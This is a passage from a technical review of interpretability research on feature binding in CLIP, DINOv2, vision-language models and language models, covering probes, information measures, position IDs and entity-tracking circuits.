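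But that figure is for scenes whose two objects have no feature in common. When the objects shared a colour or a shape, the edit led to the right scene only 38% of the time on CLEVR, and 14% of the time on a version with flat shapes. The researchers suspect that the two objects' contributions overlap, so it is hard to remove one without affecting the other. Binding also matters most in these scenes, because the objects' shared features are the ones that allow false combinations.

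A sum of object vectors records the pairings only if the object vectors are not themselves sums of feature vectors. For each object we can define a remainder, *r*(red, square) = *u*(red square) − *u*(red) − *u*(square). When we subtract the embedding of a red circle and a blue square from that of a red square and a blue circle, all the feature vectors cancel and only this is left:

*r*(red, square) + *r*(blue, circle) − *r*(red, circle) − *r*(blue, square).

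Only the remainders distinguish the two scenes, and they are small. Sums of feature vectors alone account for 84% of the variance in caption embeddings and 71% in image embeddings, 8 and 13 percentage points less than sums of object vectors. CLIP's embeddings are therefore mostly a list of features, with a small addition that depends on how the features are combined.

Uselis and colleagues also subtracted each part and trained new probes on what was left. Without the feature vectors, probes could still identify the objects in 99% of captions and 85% of images, but they could identify the individual features in only about 5% of scenes. The feature information was still there, because the objects in a scene determine its features, but a linear probe could no longer read it directly. Subtracting the object vectors instead removed both kinds of information almost completely.

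### Why the encoders might not agree

The remaining question is whether the object vectors follow a rule. Uselis and colleagues call the map from a scene's contents to its embedding the *binding function*, and CLIP has one for images and one for captions. If both functions were simple, the two encoders would probably learn compatible ones, which would also apply to combinations absent from the training data. If each encoder instead learned a separate vector for every combination, nothing would make their vectors match for a new combination.

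To measure the complexity of the binding function, they trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's embedding from a list of the scene's colours and shapes. They left some objects out of training and tested the networks on scenes made up entirely of those objects. Probes trained on the real embeddings then tried to read features and objects from the predicted ones. These are the best results from a wide range of network sizes:

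| Encoder | Features recognised | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 97% | 17% |
| DINOv2, images | 100% | 10% |
| CLIP, captions | 100% | 21% |

DINOv2 is an image encoder that Meta trained without captions. The predictors learned what red contributes to an embedding, but not how red and square combine. Two other methods, based on decision trees, did no better. The image datasets contain only 24 to 96 possible objects, so a lack of examples could explain some of the failure. But the captions used a larger set of objects, and the result was hardly better.

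So CLIP's binding function is probably complicated, but that doesn't fully explain its failures with swapped captions. CLIP also performs at chance on combinations it had probably seen in training, such as a blue cube and a red sphere. For familiar combinations, the lack of swapped captions in training seems a better explanation than poor generalisation.

### Encoders that learn to bind new combinations

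Uselis and colleagues tested whether a single embedding is too small for general binding by training new pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes of up to two objects. One encoder turned the scene into a vector of 512 numbers, and the other did the same for a query about a single feature or object. The researchers varied how many of the possible objects appeared in training, then tested the encoders on scenes containing only objects left out of training. The encoders had to rank the objects in a scene above those made by swapping their features.

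They succeeded once they had trained on enough of the possible objects. With 400 possible objects, they had to train on about half. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was usually enough. With 125,000, the largest setting, accuracy rose from below chance at 30% to nearly perfect at 40%. Recognising individual features in new objects took much less data. One vector can therefore bind features in combinations that were absent from the encoder's training data, at least for two objects.

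These experiments don't show that more data would fix CLIP's trouble with binding. The wrong answers during training included objects with swapped features, so the encoders had to learn the pairings to do well. The query encoder also dealt with only one object at a time, whereas CLIP's caption encoder has to keep two apart. Finally, the scenes were lists of tokens with markers at the start and end of each object, which made the objects trivial to separate. This last difference mattered little, since the researchers found the same pattern with pictures of squares that had differently coloured borders, even when they added noise and let the squares overlap.

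The successful encoders had simple binding functions, and the formula that fitted them best contains a product. For a red square and a blue circle, it is the sum of four feature vectors plus the term

*v*<sub>1</sub>(red) ∘ *v*<sub>1</sub>(square) ∘ *v*<sub>2</sub>(blue) ∘ *v*<sub>2</sub>(circle),

where ∘ multiplies vectors entry by entry. In the swapped scene, circle belongs to the first object and square to the second, so the term becomes *v*<sub>1</sub>(red) ∘ *v*<sub>1</sub>(circle) ∘ *v*<sub>2</sub>(blue) ∘ *v*<sub>2</sub>(square). The two differ only because each feature has one vector for the first object and another for the second. Without these numbers, both scenes would multiply the same four vectors, and the order of the factors makes no difference to the product. The object's number therefore works as a tag inside the product.

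A formula with a separate product for each object, which would bind even without the numbers, fitted less well. A plain sum failed to distinguish the objects. Across about 500 trained models, those that handled new objects better also tended to fit the product formula better. The same formula recovered almost no object information for CLIP or DINOv2.

### Binding information in bits

Accuracy on two-object scenes says little about crowded ones, and it depends on which wrong answers a test includes. Huang and colleagues instead measure how much a representation *Z* reveals about the object code *O*, the list of which possible objects are present:

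*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*).

*H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the objects before looking at *Z*, in bits, and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. They call *I*(*O*; *Z*) binding information, but some of it can come from knowing the features alone. A stricter version removes this part by conditioning on the feature code *F*:

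*I*(*O*; *Z* | *F*) = *I*(*O*; *Z*) − *I*(*F*; *Z*).

The subtraction works because the objects determine the features.

Suppose every scene contains a square and a circle, and there are four equally likely scenes:

- red square, blue circle
- blue square, red circle
- green square, yellow circle
- yellow square, green circle

With four possibilities, *H*(*O*) is 2 bits. The feature code records only whether the colours are red and blue or green and yellow, so *H*(*F*) is 1 bit, and the pairing accounts for the other bit.

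| What the representation reveals | *I*(*O*; *Z*) | *I*(*F*; *Z*) | Binding beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the two colours | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the two colours, and the pairing with 90% certainty | 1.53 | 1 | 0.53 |
| the whole scene | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits. Subtracting this from the original 2 bits leaves 1.53 bits. In the second row, a pure list of features scores 1 bit out of 2 on the simple measure and zero on the strict one.

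Nobody can compute *H*(*O* | *Z*) directly for a real network, but a probe can estimate it. The probe gives each possible scene a probability *q*, and its loss is the average of −log₂ *q* for the scene that is actually there. This loss equals *H*(*O* | *Z*) plus a penalty for wrong probabilities. Suppose a probe gives the more likely scene in the third row a probability of 70%, when the correct probability is 90%. Its loss is −0.9 log₂ 0.7 − 0.1 log₂ 0.3 = 0.64 bits, so the estimated binding information is 1.36 bits instead of 1.53. Because the penalty is never negative, a probe can only underestimate *I*(*O*; *Z*), apart from sampling error.

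The strict measure has no such guarantee, because it subtracts an estimate of the feature information. If the feature probe is poor, that estimate is too low and the result is too high.

With many objects there are too many possible scenes to list, so Huang and colleagues train one probe per object. Each probe predicts whether its object is present, and its input also includes the correct answers for the objects before it in a fixed order. In the example above, given that there is a red square, the probe for the blue circle can predict with certainty that the circle is present. The loss for the whole scene is the sum of the probes' losses.

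### The summary token and the patches

Huang and colleagues applied the measure to DINOv2-Large, a Vision Transformer (a transformer for images). Besides the patches, it has a summary token that collects information about the whole image. Their test images were crowded, each with 18 objects drawn from the 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. *H*(*O*) was 39.9 bits and *H*(*F*) was 7.0, which left 32.9 bits for binding beyond features.

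| Representation and probe | Binding information (bits) | Share of the 39.9 bits | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| summary token, linear | 5.7 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| summary token, quadratic | 17.9 | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| summary token, deep network | 19.4 | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| all patches, attention and quadratic | 36.8 | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The summary token therefore contains less than half of the binding information, if the deep network missed little. Most of the binding information it contains is quadratic, meaning that a probe has to multiply entries of the vector together to read it. The researchers then forced all objects of the same colour to share one part of the probe's weights and all objects of the same shape to share another. This lost only 2.4 bits, which suggests that much of the code combines colour and shape in a regular way.

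This seems to conflict with Uselis and colleagues' finding that a product formula could not be fitted to DINOv2. But they tested objects that were missing from training, whereas Huang and colleagues tested new sets of objects that had each appeared in training. Huang and colleagues' probe was therefore never tested on an object with an unfamiliar combination of properties.

The linear result also seems to conflict with how well linear probes did on two-object scenes. The number of objects probably explains the difference, not the model, because Uselis and colleagues' linear probes could identify the objects in over 90% of DINOv2's embeddings of CLEVR scenes. Small additions for each combination are much harder to read when a scene has 18 combinations than when it has two.

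Both CLIP models tested scored higher on this measure than DINOv2-Large. Huang and colleagues joined the summary token to the average of the patches and used scenes with up to seven colours and seven shapes. Beyond features, the combined representation contained 47.7% of the binding information for the standard CLIP model, 56.4% for a higher-resolution version and 41.8% for DINOv2-Large. On CLEVR scenes, the two CLIP models reached about 68% and DINOv2 reached 61%. Binding is harder when objects hide each other. DINOv2's share on such scenes fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as the camera moved from a high angle to a low one.

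The high figure for the patches is weaker evidence of binding than it seems. The image itself contains all the binding information, and as Huang and colleagues prove, no later layer can contain more of it than an earlier one. Their probe used attention to pick out patches, and when the object was present, the attention nearly always peaked on a patch that showed it. A patch that covers most of a small red square contains both red and square, so the network doesn't have to bind them. The result does establish that DINOv2 preserves the binding information in a form that attention can use, which is what matters for a model that reads the patches. As the paper acknowledges, it doesn't establish that any network uses that information.

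### Whether two patches belong to the same object

Objects usually extend over many patches, so the encoder also has to work out which patches go together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to predict whether two patches show the same object. For patches with activations *x* and *y*, the probability is

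σ(*x*<sup>T</sup>*Wy* + *b*),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the matrix *W* and the number *b*.

A linear probe cannot tell whether two patches belong to the same object, because it gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. If one object's patches score *a* and the other's score *b*, matching pairs get 2*a* or 2*b*, and a mixed pair gets *a* + *b*, which always lies between them. The mixed pair can therefore never score lower than both matching pairs. Multiplying the two scores can separate mixed pairs from matching ones. If one object's patches score 1 and the other's score −1, matching pairs give 1 and mixed pairs give −1.

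On photographs of everyday scenes, the quadratic probe was right for 90.2% of patch pairs at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time, and a threshold on the distance between the two patches' embeddings reached 77.2%. The quadratic probe also did better than probes that first assign each patch to a kind of object, such as car or boat, and then compare the results. In a test image with two identical red cars, the middle layers represented the cars as distinct, but later layers increasingly represented them as one.

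The result depends on how the encoder was trained:

| Encoder | Training task | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | produce matching outputs for different views of an image | 90.2% |
| supervised ViT-L | name the main object | 84.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L | match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE ViT-L | fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

All four encoders are Vision Transformers of about the same size, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the grouping. The training task may not be the only cause, because the encoders also differ in their training images. In addition, DINOv2 processed each picture whole, while Li and colleagues cut the pictures into smaller crops for encoders built for smaller images, such as CLIP. This puts those encoders at a disadvantage, because patches in different crops cannot exchange information.

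To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues took the part of each activation that the probe reads and shuffled it between the patches of an image. They then retrained a simple classifier to outline the objects. Its score, the average overlap between the predicted and true outlines, fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they instead gave every patch of an object the average value for that object, the score rose to 37.0%. The shuffle also raised the loss on DINOv2's own training task from 0.618 to 0.675.

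These changes fit the idea that the grouping is useful, but shuffling part of an activation can do harm for other reasons. The same part may also carry information about colour or texture, and the experiment did not include a control shuffle of a random part of the same size. Attention in the following layers correlated only weakly with the probe's scores (0.16 and 0.20 in two examples). Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

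### Grouping patches and assigning features

Grouping patches into objects differs from binding features to objects. Suppose a red square covers nine patches and a blue circle covers nine others. An encoder that groups perfectly represents the first nine as belonging together. But the patch in the middle of the square shows only red, and the corner patches reveal the shape. To represent a red square, the network still has to combine colour and shape evidence from across the group and keep the result separate from the circle's colour and shape.

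An encoder can therefore group patches correctly and still lose track of which colour goes with which shape, for example if it then adds the colours and shapes of both groups into one vector. Similarly, according to Huang and colleagues, earlier networks with built-in slots for objects are good at dividing an image into regions but often attach complex attributes such as texture to the wrong object. An encoder can also keep an object's properties together without grouping patches if the object fits inside a single patch.

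CLIP does reasonably well at grouping, and its image embedding records which object has which property in simple scenes, so its failure with swapped captions comes mainly from how it compares images with text. Models that generate text about images usually read all the patches instead of comparing two embeddings. They can still mix up objects in crowded scenes, although the patches probably contain most of the information the models need. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) traces such errors to failures in a mechanism that indexes objects by their location.

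## Whether location serves as the tag in vision-language models

The objects in a picture are not introduced in any order, so a vision-language model could instead use location as the tag that joins a colour to a shape. In most of these models, a vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, and a language model reads these vectors as image tokens alongside the words of the prompt. Either network could produce the tag.

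### Finding the location before the features

Assouel and colleagues gave vision-language models a picture and an unfinished caption. Suppose the picture shows an orange triangle on the left and a purple one on the right, and the caption is "There is an orange triangle and a". The model should continue with "purple triangle". On their account it does this in three stages, each with its own set of attention heads:

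1. At the words "orange triangle", *ID retrieval heads* match the description with the image and fetch the triangle's position ID, a vector that indicates where the object is but not its colour or shape.
2. At the last word of the caption, *ID selection heads* use the IDs fetched so far to select the ID of the object that the caption has not mentioned.
3. *Feature retrieval heads* use that ID to find the right image tokens and fetch the colour and shape.

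The activations at the last word fit this order. In layer 19 of Qwen2-VL, activations for different locations formed separate clusters, while those for different colours and shapes overlapped. In layer 27 it was the other way round.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers swapped the two triangles in the picture, kept the caption, and copied the output of individual heads from this run into the run on the original picture. In the swapped picture, the purple triangle is on the left. A head that selects a location should therefore direct the original run to the left, where the orange triangle is, and make the model more likely to repeat "orange". A head that retrieves colours should not have this effect, because the missing triangle is purple in both pictures. The heads that had this effect at the last word were mainly in layers 18 and 19. With the same test at the words "orange triangle",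 the researchers found the ID retrieval heads in layers 12 to 16. They found the feature retrieval heads in layers 20 to 27 by changing only the missing object's features. They found the same progression in seven models of the Qwen and Llava families.

They then edited the IDs in realistic pictures of two coloured animals by subtracting one side's average vector and adding the other's. In all seven models and for all three sets of heads, this redirected the model to the other animal's colour more than 79% of the time. These are best-case figures because they come from the edit size and number of heads that worked best.

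### Questions that do not mention location

A model that uses location to complete captions might still answer "What is the color of the square?" by using shape to find the square and then reading off its colour. Assouel and colleagues tested this by editing the keys of the image tokens. They averaged the keys at each location over many pictures, which cancelled out colour and shape and left a location component, then swapped this component between two objects. If the heads that retrieve the colour use shape to find the square, the swap should change nothing, because the rest of the square's keys stay the same. If they use location, they should retrieve the other object's colour.

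The model did name the other object's colour. In an earlier version of the paper, Assouel and colleagues report success rates of 93% to 99% for Qwen2-VL-7B when they edited layers 21 to 28, and much lower rates for earlier layers. In the later version, they report that the edit was also highly effective in five other models. These results are better evidence for location as a tag than the caption experiments, because the question doesn't refer to location.

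The model still has to match the word "square" with the image at some point to find which location to use. Location is an intermediate step, and it works differently from the tags in Feng and Steinhardt's account, which connect two words in different places. In a picture, the square's patches already contain both its shape and its colour, so the position ID only has to direct attention back to them, like the pointer in a lookback.

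The position ID can also depend on an object's place within a group, not just its coordinates in the image. Assouel and colleagues placed groups of four objects in different corners of a 3×3 grid, so that the object in the centre was sometimes the top left of its group and sometimes the bottom right. In the Qwen models, the IDs mainly reflected the object's place in the group rather than its place in the grid. The Llava models showed less of a preference.

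### Weak position IDs and binding errors

To find out why models make more binding errors when objects share features, Assouel and colleagues compared pictures whose objects all had different colours and shapes with pictures that combined a few colours and shapes in every possible way. The activations represented location less clearly when objects shared features, both at the words of the caption and at the final token. To test whether this caused the errors, they replaced the final token's activation at layer 18 with its average over the pictures without shared features in which the missing object was at the same location.

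| Grid | Varied objects | Shared features | Shared features, activation replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4×4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. However, it also supplies the right location, so it would correct any mistake in working out which object was missing, such as losing track of what the caption had already covered. The result shows that about half of the additional errors arise before the model fetches the features, but not that blurred IDs cause them.

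The earlier version did not explain why shared features would weaken the IDs. Attention to partly matching objects may explain it. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) measured where Qwen2.5-VL-7B attends when it searches for one object among 49 others. Of those others, it attended mostly to the ones that shared the target's colour or shape. Attention returns a weighted average, so these partial matches could shift the location it returns. Suppose the model looks for a red square at (0, 0) and gives it 70% of the weight, with 15% each for a red circle at (1, 0) and a blue square at (0, 1). The average location is then (0.15, 0.15). With dozens of partial matches, the average could be closer to another object than to the target. Haputhanthri and colleagues did not measure the ID retrieval heads separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

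### Two sources of location information

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) investigates which network supplies the location, using pictures of three coloured squares in a row or column. For a row of red, green and blue squares, a typical prompt is "The color of the square to the left of the green square is".

Linear probes trained on image tokens, as the language model receives them from the vision encoder, almost always predicted correctly whether a token came from the left, middle or right square. When applied to the background, the probes gave the tokens above and below each square the same label as the square itself. The location information therefore covers whole vertical strips of the image.

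An interchange intervention showed that the model uses these strips. The researchers took a second picture with the colours reversed (blue, green, red) and replaced the left strip of the original with the right strip of the second picture, and vice versa. Each strip and its replacement contain a square of the same colour, so only the location information changed. The model then answered "blue" instead of "red". Replacing only the squares' own tokens did not reliably change the answer.

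To isolate the language model's contribution, Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's location information. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour that appeared alone in the centre of a picture, and took the background from an empty picture. The accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 100% to 60% for coloured squares, and to 43% for pictures of everyday objects. Taking chance to be 33%, they infer that the language model partly makes up for the loss. But the question names the middle item, so guessing between the other two would give 50% accuracy, and 60% is not far above that.

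Their patching results are more convincing. With the encoder's location information removed, swapping the squares' activations changed the answer in layers 11 to 20 but not in earlier layers. The early activations contained no location information to swap, so the language model must have added it in the middle layers, presumably from the tokens' positions in its input. The location information it adds is almost entirely relative, whereas the encoder provides both relative and absolute location.

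The finding about strips seems to conflict with the key experiments, where editing an object's own tokens was enough. But Assouel and colleagues edited keys in several late layers at once, while Cui and colleagues replaced activations one layer at a time, so later layers could still take the original location from the background. The questions also differed, since finding the square to the left of another requires comparing locations.

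In Pixtral-12B, unlike in the other four models, exchanging strips affected answers only in layers 8 to 17 of the language model, which suggests that the language model computes the order itself. Cui and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Pixtral answered only 55% to 63% of the questions about artificial pictures correctly. But it answered 90% of their questions about photographs correctly, far more than two models that do use the encoder's information, so relying on the language model is not always a handicap.

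Other papers place parts of this process in different layers or networks. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* that models add spatial IDs to the activations of object words in early layers and then reason with those words. This fits the ID retrieval stage, which also brings locations to the words of the caption, although Assouel and colleagues found that stage in somewhat later layers. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* describes a vision transformer that receives both language and the image, and develops stages for binding features and locating the object inside the visual network. Where a model computes the tag may therefore depend on which of its networks receives the question.

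### Amplifying the signal in photographs

If the encoder's location information is too weak in some photographs, strengthening it should correct errors. Cui and colleagues tested this with questions such as "Is the dog to the left or to the right of the newspaper?" They asked every question twice, once with the options in each order, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right. They then added the directions learned by their probes to every image token.

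| | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy without the edit | 53% | 60% |
| errors corrected, best strength for each question | 40% | 55% |
| errors corrected, one strength for all questions | 27% | 43% |
| errors corrected, random directions at one strength | 8% | 13% |
| accuracy when every question is asked again with the edit | 54% | 71% |

The paper's headline figures, in the second row, use the best strength for each question, which nobody could choose without knowing the answers. The last row also counts right answers that the edit makes wrong. For Qwen2-VL-2B, accuracy still rises by 11 percentage points. For Gemma, the edit corrects 23% of the wrong answers but makes 19% of the right ones wrong, so the net gain is only about 1 point. At the same strength, accuracy on seven general benchmarks falls by up to 5 points.

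It is also unclear why the edit works. The paper's formula adds the same vector to every image token, so the addition cannot indicate that the dog is on the left and the newspaper on the right. It may lead later layers to rely more on location information already present. The comparison with random directions shows that the choice of direction matters, but not how it helps. Finally, these questions are about where objects are, so the results don't show that a stronger location signal would stop a model from attaching a colour to the wrong shape.

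### Pointing to one object at a time

Vision-language models can also go through a scene one location at a time, as Treisman and Gelade proposed people do, by writing each object's coordinates before they answer. Molmo-7B was trained to point this way, and Haputhanthri and colleagues found that its attention moves from object to object as it writes. Attention matched the coordinates most closely in layer 19. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model tended to write the other object's coordinates. If the other object came later in the sequence, the model continued from there and skipped the objects in between.

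They then fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two tasks. One version learned to answer directly, while the other learned to list each object's coordinates, shape and colour first. In the search task, the model had to say whether a picture of 50 objects contained, for example, a blue H. Both versions were almost perfect when there was a single target, even for combinations that had not been targets during fine-tuning. Only the version that listed the objects remained accurate when there were more targets, although extra targets should make the task easier. The direct version had apparently learned a shortcut, perhaps checking whether one object differed from the rest.

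In the counting task, the models trained on pictures with up to 10 objects and were then tested on pictures with 11 to 15. The pointing version did well, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% for larger counts. This is weak evidence about binding, because the direct version had never given an answer above 10 in training, and the pointing version numbers its coordinates, so it can copy the last number as its answer. On photographs, both versions had difficulty even with counts they had trained on, although pointing still generalised better.

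The most useful evidence is that the model became less accurate in two variants of the pointing task. In one, dots replaced the coordinates, though the model still numbered and described every object. In the other, the model wrote each description before the coordinates, so it had the same information in a different order. Naming the location first therefore helps, as we would expect if the model uses location to retrieve features. After fine-tuning, the model also attended more to the target and much less to the distractors. But Haputhanthri and colleagues did not measure position IDs, so we don't know whether pointing makes the IDs clearer or bypasses them by putting the location into the text. Their method also requires training examples that list every object's coordinates, which they consider impractical for a broad range of tasks.

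### Overlapping and moving objects

Location should work badly as a tag when two objects are in the same place, such as a red ring around a blue dot. The experiments largely avoid this case. Most place objects in separate cells of a grid, and although one animal could partly hide another in the animal pictures, there was always a clear left and right animal. Cui and colleagues came closest to testing it, using photographs in which one object is in front of another. Amplifying the probe's directions corrected 76% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors on these, compared with 27% for random directions. But an object in front usually appears lower in the photograph, so the two locations may still have differed. Asking for the colours of the ring and the dot would be a better test. If location is the only tag, models should mix these up more often than the colours of two objects side by side.

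An object's spatial ID can change when the object moves. Kang and colleagues report that video models also have a temporal ID, which works like the spatial one. Together, the two could distinguish a car on the left in one frame from a car on the right in a later frame, but neither indicates that it is the same car. A model would need some other way to carry over information about the car, such as matching its appearance. Relative IDs can cause the same problem even when an object stays still, because its ID can change when other objects appear or leave.

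## What happens to a binding when a property changes

A model that reads "The key is in box A. The key is moved to box B. Where is the key?" must answer "box B", even if it first bound the key to box A. It could rewrite the binding when it reads the second sentence, then look up the key's current place when it reaches the question. Or it could keep both statements and work out only at the question which one is current. Tests in which the facts never change can't distinguish these two methods, and *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) argues that such tests don't even show that a model can revise a property.

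To update a binding, a left-to-right language model would have to store a new record at a later token, such as the full stop after the sentence describing the change, and use that record instead of the old one. It can't change the activations of the sentence that gave the old property, because later words don't affect them.

Interchange interventions can distinguish the two hypotheses. Replacing "box A" in the first sentence of the original example would not distinguish them, because the key ends up in box B wherever it started. The first row of the table therefore uses a different second sentence, "The contents of box A are moved to box B", and the question "What is in box B?"

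| Activation replaced | If the model rewrites the binding | If it waits for the question |
|---|---|---|
| "key" in the first sentence, in late layers, with "coin" | "key", which the new record already contains | "coin", because the model fetches the word from there |
| full stop after the move, with one from a text where the key goes to box C | "box C" | "box B" |
| end of the question, in middle layers, with one from a text where a lamp moves instead of the key | "box B", because both texts make the same request | "box A", because the activation points to the first statement |

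### Early evidence for rewriting

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied BART and T5. Their encoders read the whole text in both directions, so the activations for early words can reflect later events. The texts list the contents of several beakers and then describe someone draining, pouring and mixing them. A linear probe on T5's activations at a beaker's initial description predicted its final contents correctly 75.5% of the time. This is a modest improvement over assuming that nothing had changed, which would be right 62.7% of the time, and over probes on an untrained network, which reached 64.9%.

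Their editing experiment is more convincing. Two texts began with the same list of beakers, but one ended by emptying the first beaker and the other by emptying the second. The researchers copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. T5 then wrote instructions consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unedited texts. The description has the same wording in both texts, so the encoder must have added information about the emptying to its activations. This supports the view that the model rewrites an object's stored contents when they change, although adding a mark that means "drained" would produce the same result.

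### Objects in boxes

In 2023, Kim and Schuster introduced a harder test, which lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects. They found that GPT-3.5 could track the contents but GPT-3 could not, and suspected that training on code made the difference. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal tested this by comparing models with versions trained further on code. The code versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B did clearly better, but the gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B. Additional training on mathematics had no consistent benefit.

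They also reported results by the number of operations that affected the box in question. The original Llama 7B was right 98% of the time when no operations affected the box and 4% of the time when any did, so an overall average would be a poor measure of tracking.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) dispute that models need to be large or specialised in code to track entities, in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. They gave models and people short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, then asked where an object ended up. A Pythia model with only 410 million parameters matched the human participants, and two models with about 70 billion were almost always right. Human accuracy on open questions fell from 87% for one object in one place to 65% for three objects.

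However, the small models had an easier task than those in the box test, because they only had to give the right place a higher probability than a wrong one. In a story like the one about the key, the last sentence about the object also contains its location, so a model could succeed by finding that sentence. Listing a box's contents after several operations requires combining information from more than one sentence.

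### The rebinding circuit

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied the internals of four Gemma and Llama models. In their texts, box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. They then tell the model to swap the items in S and R and ask what R contains.

Suppose the model tags the three pairs 0, 1 and 2. If it rewrites, it attaches the sock to R and the rabbit to S as soon as it reads the swap. If it waits, it leaves the pairs unchanged and changes the question's tag according to the rule 0 → 1, 1 → 0, 2 → 2. A question about R then leads to pair 1, which contains the sock.

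Their first test corresponds to the first row of the table. Replacing the activation at "sock" in the original list, even in later layers, still changed the answer, so the model retrieved the word from there rather than from an updated record. Information about the boxes instead passed through the swap sentence and the question to the colon just before the answer.

They then replaced the activation at the full stop after the swap and asked about each box in turn. If that token held a complete new record, the replacement should have changed the answers for both swapped boxes, but it affected only one. Replacing the activation at the final colon had a stronger and more consistent effect, but the colon comes after the question and could carry the answer under either hypothesis. The full stop result is better evidence that the model doesn't apply the swap until the question, though the test would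 miss a record stored elsewhere in the swap sentence.

To find the attention heads involved, Oh and Demberg used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another. They describe five groups, which work in this order:

1. *Binding anchors* write the identity of the box to be swapped into the residual stream.
2. *Swap position transmitters* read it and pass it on along the swap path.
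3. *Position updaters* use it to attend to the earlier box whose binding now applies.
4. *Dereferencers* bring this binding to the final colon, where it serves as a pointer, as in a lookback.
5. *Answer retrievers* follow the pointer to "sock" and raise its logit.

In Gemma-2-9B, keeping just 38 of the 672 heads and replacing the output of the others with averages preserved most of the model's accuracy.

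| | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy, full model | 100% | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| accuracy, circuit only | 89% | 91% | 71% | 84% |
| accuracy, random heads | 34% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| attention shift, query edited | 2.66 | 0.26 | −0.46 | 0.18 |
| attention shift, keys edited | 2.08 | 0.29 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| attention shift, both edited | −0.12 | −0.04 | 1.69 | 0.98 |

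The first three rows show that a small set of heads is nearly enough for the task. They don't show that the computation has five steps, because the researchers borrowed the roles from the 2024 entity-tracking circuit and ran their search for exactly five rounds. In Gemma-2-9B, no binding anchors remained after the researchers removed the heads that contributed little.

The evidence for the pointer is better. Oh and Demberg wrote a second text whose correct answer was in the first pair, then copied only the dereferencers' attention pattern from that text into the run on the original. In Gemma-2-9B, this raised the logit of "rabbit", the object in the original's first pair, by 6.79. When the second text instead had new objects in the same order, copying the pattern raised the logit of that text's answer by only 0.26. The dereferencers therefore mainly select a pair rather than carry the object's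 name. They played a similar role in the other models, except Llama-3.2-3B.

The last three rows of the table test whether the dereferencers find the pair by matching tags. If they do, changing the tag in the query should redirect attention to another pair, exchanging the tags in the keys should do the same, and the two changes together should cancel out. The numbers are changes in the logarithm of the attention ratio between the two pairs, so 2.66 means that the ratio rose about fourteenfold. Gemma-2-9B behaved as predicted. The effects were tiny in Gemma-3-12B, and the two changes did not cancel out in the Llama models, so the evidence for tag matching comes mostly from one model.

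Even on this account, the model partly processes the change before it reads the question. It apparently stores information about the change and applies it later.

A swap is also a special case because it leaves exactly one object in each box. If box B already contained a coin when the key was moved there, it would contain two objects, and exchanging tags could not represent that.

### Adding, removing and moving objects

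*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied these operations, mainly in CodeLlama-13B. The prompts end with unfinished sentences such as "Box 1 contains the". At the last word, linear probes for whether a given object was in the box in question were almost 90% accurate (chance is about 50%). Probes for the location of every object in the text were less than 30% accurate (chance is about 12%).

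By then, however, the model might have discarded information about the other boxes. A more direct test is to probe for a box's new contents at the point where an operation mentions the box. Probes there found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were really there. At the end of the prompt, the figures were 63% and 57%. This suggests that the model waits rather than updating the contents at each operation, although the researchers tested the operation tokens only in the last layer, where a record from the middle layers might no longer be readable. They also found no sign that the model works through the changes one at a time across layers.

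Adding an object works much like the original binding. Both pass on the order of mention in the same subspaces, though they use partly different attention heads. Removal is cruder, because the model puts a "remove tag" on the object in the removal sentence, which makes that object a less likely answer for every box. Erasing the tag at the object's token brought the object back into the answer, while erasing it at the box's token had no effect.

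Moving an object combines removal and addition. In the key example, the second sentence would give the key a remove tag and give box B an "exist tag" for the key. The exist tag must outweigh the remove tag, or the key would disappear from box B as well.

A removal that ignores the box should cause specific errors, and Tang and colleagues wrote texts to provoke them. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out:

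| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| the hat is in box 3; remove the hat from box 0; what is in box 3? | 84% | 49% |
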